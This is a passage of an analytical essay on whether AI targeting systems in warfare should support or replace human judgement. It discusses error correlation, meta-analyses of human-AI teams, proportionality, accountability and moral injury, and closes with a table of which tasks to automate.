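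A human reviewer catches fewer of the machine's mistakes when she tends to make the same ones. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the chance that both are wrong as (1−h)(1−m) plus the correlation between their errors times the square root of h(1−h)m(1−m), where h and m are the human's and the machine's accuracy. With a correlation of 0.3, she can catch at most 38 of the machine's 100 mistakes, compared with 85 if their errors were independent. The Minab school is an extreme example. Everyone who worked from the database had the same wrong label, so asking five more people who trusted it would not have helped.

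*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models on questions about AI safety, and 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. A person was therefore a better check on a model than a second model was. A correlation of 0.41 would still put the threshold in the example at 91 percent, though the correlation may differ for satellite images.

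### What happens in real pairs

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI pairs beat people working alone but did worse on average than the better of the two partners. When the person was the better partner, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the machine. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the machine with 73 percent and the pair with 69 percent. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the same machine 73 percent and the pair 90 percent.

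Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than the better partner alone (by 0.35). Pairs did better when each partner handled a different part of the task, though that comparison can't prove that dividing the work caused the gain.

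People could fall short by deferring too much or too little. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that a person working with a stronger machine outperforms the machine alone only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong, assuming the person keeps any answer the two agree on. They then examined seven clinical studies. In the four where the pair failed, the machine was stronger than the person and most overrides were wrong. They call this a "dominance trap" and suspect that a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it. But their own counts suggest that people deferred too little. When radiologists read knee scans, they kept a right answer 202 times when the machine was wrong and gave it up 21 times. They also kept a wrong answer 238 times when the machine was right and switched 46 times. The other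 three failures show the same pattern.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 41,000 decisions across ten datasets. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34 percent of the time, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80 percent of the time. Based on the shares reported in the paper, people settled about 52 percent of the disagreements correctly, but needed about 62 percent to match the AI's accuracy.

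The case for removing the person is good where the machine is clearly more accurate and only the number of right answers matters. Berger and colleagues propose keeping people involved by having one person and the machine judge separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. This beat ordinary advice in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, and needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. It would also keep the first person in practice, since she judges before seeing the machine's answer. But tiebreakers rejected the machine's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time.

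The number of right answers is a poor measure for air strikes, because it gives a missed radar the same weight as a bombed school. Suppose that a strike may go ahead only if the officer and the machine both say the site is military, and that each is equally accurate on military and civilian sites. The machine alone would pass 50 of every 1,000 civilian sites, while the two together would pass about 8, or about 31 with the shared errors above. However, the pair would also reject between 170 and 190 of every 1,000 military sites, against 50 for the machine alone. The officer therefore makes the results worse when judged by accuracy alone, but her check is well worth having for anyone living in the civilian buildings. The military loss is modest for a planned strike on a site that will still be there tomorrow. The same rule would be disastrous for missile defence, where wrongly rejecting a target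 can let a missile through.

### No answer key for proportionality

In the formula, m is the machine's rate of right answers. Proportionality judgements have no agreed right answers, so m is undefined for them, and no experiment could show that a machine is 95 percent accurate at making them.

Supporters of replacement reasonably reply that people can make the judgement in advance. Riesen considers it an empirical question whether a machine can reliably apply what people have already decided about surrender or acceptable civilian harm. A limit that lawyers and officers debated for a month may well be wiser than one a tired major improvises. American doctrine already has such a limit, the non-combatant casualty value, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses it as a threshold in testing how language models choose targets.

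A model that stays below the limit on expected civilian deaths passes that part of the test, but this shows only that it obeys the limit. The limit may not suit the attack, because the law compares the expected deaths with the military advantage expected from that attack. Under a limit of ten, killing five civilians may be defensible to destroy a missile launcher but not to destroy an empty truck. A fixed limit is therefore better for forbidding strikes than for authorising them. Software could block every strike above the limit and leave a person free to refuse any below it, which is much safer than letting the software approve strikes.

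### Who understood the decision?

States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have agreed that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats this principle. The dispute is over what a person must have understood to be held accountable for a death, not over the principle itself.

An officer who switches on a missile defence system doesn't judge each missile, but she can reasonably answer for what it does in the next hour because she can know what it will fire at, how often it failed in tests and whether friendly aircraft are nearby. Bombing buildings is different because the facts that matter change from one building to the next. She may know that a targeting system is right 95 percent of the time and still not know whether there are children in a particular building. If she relies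 on the general figure alone, she can answer for the policy of using the system, but no one can give the family of someone killed a reason for that strike.

Riesen replies that responsibility will move to the people who design, buy and regulate the weapons. He concedes that diffused blame might make drone pilots careless, but says it can't affect how a machine behaves. Diffused blame can still affect everyone around the machine, including the general who sets the error rate and the company that decides how long to test. After Minab, officials blamed staff who relied too heavily on Maven, and Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the data. Riesen thinks eleven small burdens are better than one large one, but when more parties share the blame, each can more easily blame another, and there is no guarantee that anyone will take responsibility.

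### A test range and a war

The case for replacement assumes that the machine's judgement is better than the human's, but which is better can vary from place to place. In the tests before the Iran war, Maven was right about 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent. At those rates, if their errors were independent, the analysts would be right in 78 percent of disagreements, so removing them would clearly have been a mistake. Newer software may now be more accurate than the analysts. But a force that replaced its analysts after one good test would have nobody left to notice if the software did worse than people in unfamiliar terrain.

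An enemy also tries to make the machine fail. It can paint decoys, copy the radio habits of a civilian convoy or park launchers where the training images showed none. People fall for tricks too, but different officers fall for different ones, while every copy of a program makes the same mistake until someone fixes it. The DASH experiments had no opponent corrupting the data, and the organisers simulated the weather by hand, using cards to announce that an airfield had closed.

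These objections count against handing over a task on the basis of a short trial. They would be much weaker if a system had kept outperforming people through years of operations against opponents who were trying to fool it.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

A machine that is wrong 5 percent of the time makes a third as many mistakes per target as an officer who is wrong 15 percent of the time. But if the machine lets an armed force attack more than three times as many targets, the force will hit more of the wrong places in total. The number of targets has risen by far more than that in recent wars, although nobody can say how much of the rise software caused.

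Shereshevsky thinks the greater danger is the loss of restraint in choosing targets, and that this would be true even if the machine never made a mistake. Armies habitually leave many lawful targets alone. In an article with Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, he treats this habit as part of a principle of restraint at the heart of the law of war, and argues that mass target production erodes that restraint. A campaign could then kill far more civilians than any before it, even if every strike passed a proportionality test.

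One of their remedies is a stricter test for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allow civilian harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what makes a target valuable, and that a defender who knew the limit might place its soldiers among just enough civilians that a strike would exceed it.

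The argument is still theoretical, and supporters of speed could reply that a side that destroys its enemy's launchers in a week may end the war sooner and spare lives. That is possible, but it depends on the war's aims, and choosing 1,000 targets a day does not make those aims more achievable. Designers can also build in restraint. An army could fully automate the identification of targets and still cap the number it attacks each day, and the cap would protect civilians better than an exhausted officer approving every target on an unlimited list.

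### Moral injury and character

Anyone who cares about soldiers' virtue has reason to consider whether machines could spare them moral injury. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar describe moral injury as a deterioration of character, which a just society has a duty to prevent. A soldier who comes home unable to trust anyone, or convinced that he is a monster, has lost some of the qualities that Vallor wants armies to cultivate. Cappuccio and colleagues weigh this loss against moral deskilling and ask whether replacing soldiers prevents moral injury more effectively than other methods. They think replacement involves troubling trade-offs for military virtue.

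Moral injury harms soldiers who have killed or witnessed something terrible. Moral deskilling damages an officer who may feel perfectly well, and the people harmed as a result are mostly strangers. Relieving soldiers' distress is therefore a weak reason, by itself, to replace their judgement. An officer may feel no guilt because she did nothing wrong, because she didn't know what she had done, or because she no longer cares, and only the first is good for anyone else.

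Letting a machine decide when to fire also doesn't spare everyone the moral burden. People can suffer moral injury from failing to prevent something, and an operator who watches her system kill a family may blame herself for not stopping it. She is worst off in the arrangement that armies now favour, in which a person formally approves each strike but has 20 seconds and no independent evidence. If the strike goes wrong, she bears the guilt and may be prosecuted, though she never had much chance to act well. The advocates of replacement are right to object to this arrangement. An armed force that will not give a person the time and information to judge should stop treating her approval as proof that somebody judged, and should name the commander who chose the pace as responsible.

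Commanders can reduce moral injury among those who have to judge without taking the judgement away from them. They can rotate staff, share the hardest decisions among several officers and tell people honestly what happened afterwards. Riesen's panel is one example, and it does not require a machine.

### Which tasks to hand over

| Task | Better case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down rockets and missiles | Replacement, in areas and at times that people choose | Seconds to act, and testers can score the results; friendly aircraft are the main danger |
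| Calculating routes, fuel, blast and the match of weapon to target | Replacement of the calculation, with expert spot checks | Large amounts of data and clear failures, as in the DASH tests |
| Searching images for launchers | Support, with the work divided | Volume favours the machine, while people catch some of its different errors |
| Drafting orders and briefings | Support for trained staff; unaided practice for students | AI saves many hours, but planners learn by writing orders |
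| Deciding what a building is and who uses it | Support, with an independent human judgement first | Facts go out of date, and a wrong strike costs more than a missed one |
| Weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage | Upskilling, with software that can block but not approve | No answer key, and somebody has to be able to give reasons |
| Setting the number of targets and the acceptable error rate | Upskilling of senior commanders and ministers | These choices determine the total harm |

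The row about rockets should be read alongside the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Even when a system replaces human judgement in rocket defence, people still decide when to switch it to automatic, and whoever decides must know where friendly aircraft are and how the system has mistaken them before.

Identification is the row most likely to change. If machines come to identify buildings correctly 99 percent of the time, an officer who is right 85 percent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the machine's, would have to settle about 95 percent of their disagreements correctly to improve overall accuracy. An armed force could then sensibly let software rule out the sites it rates as civilian, with no human check, and have people check the sites the force wants to bomb. A site wrongly ruled out would usually be a missed target, which the force could attack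 later.
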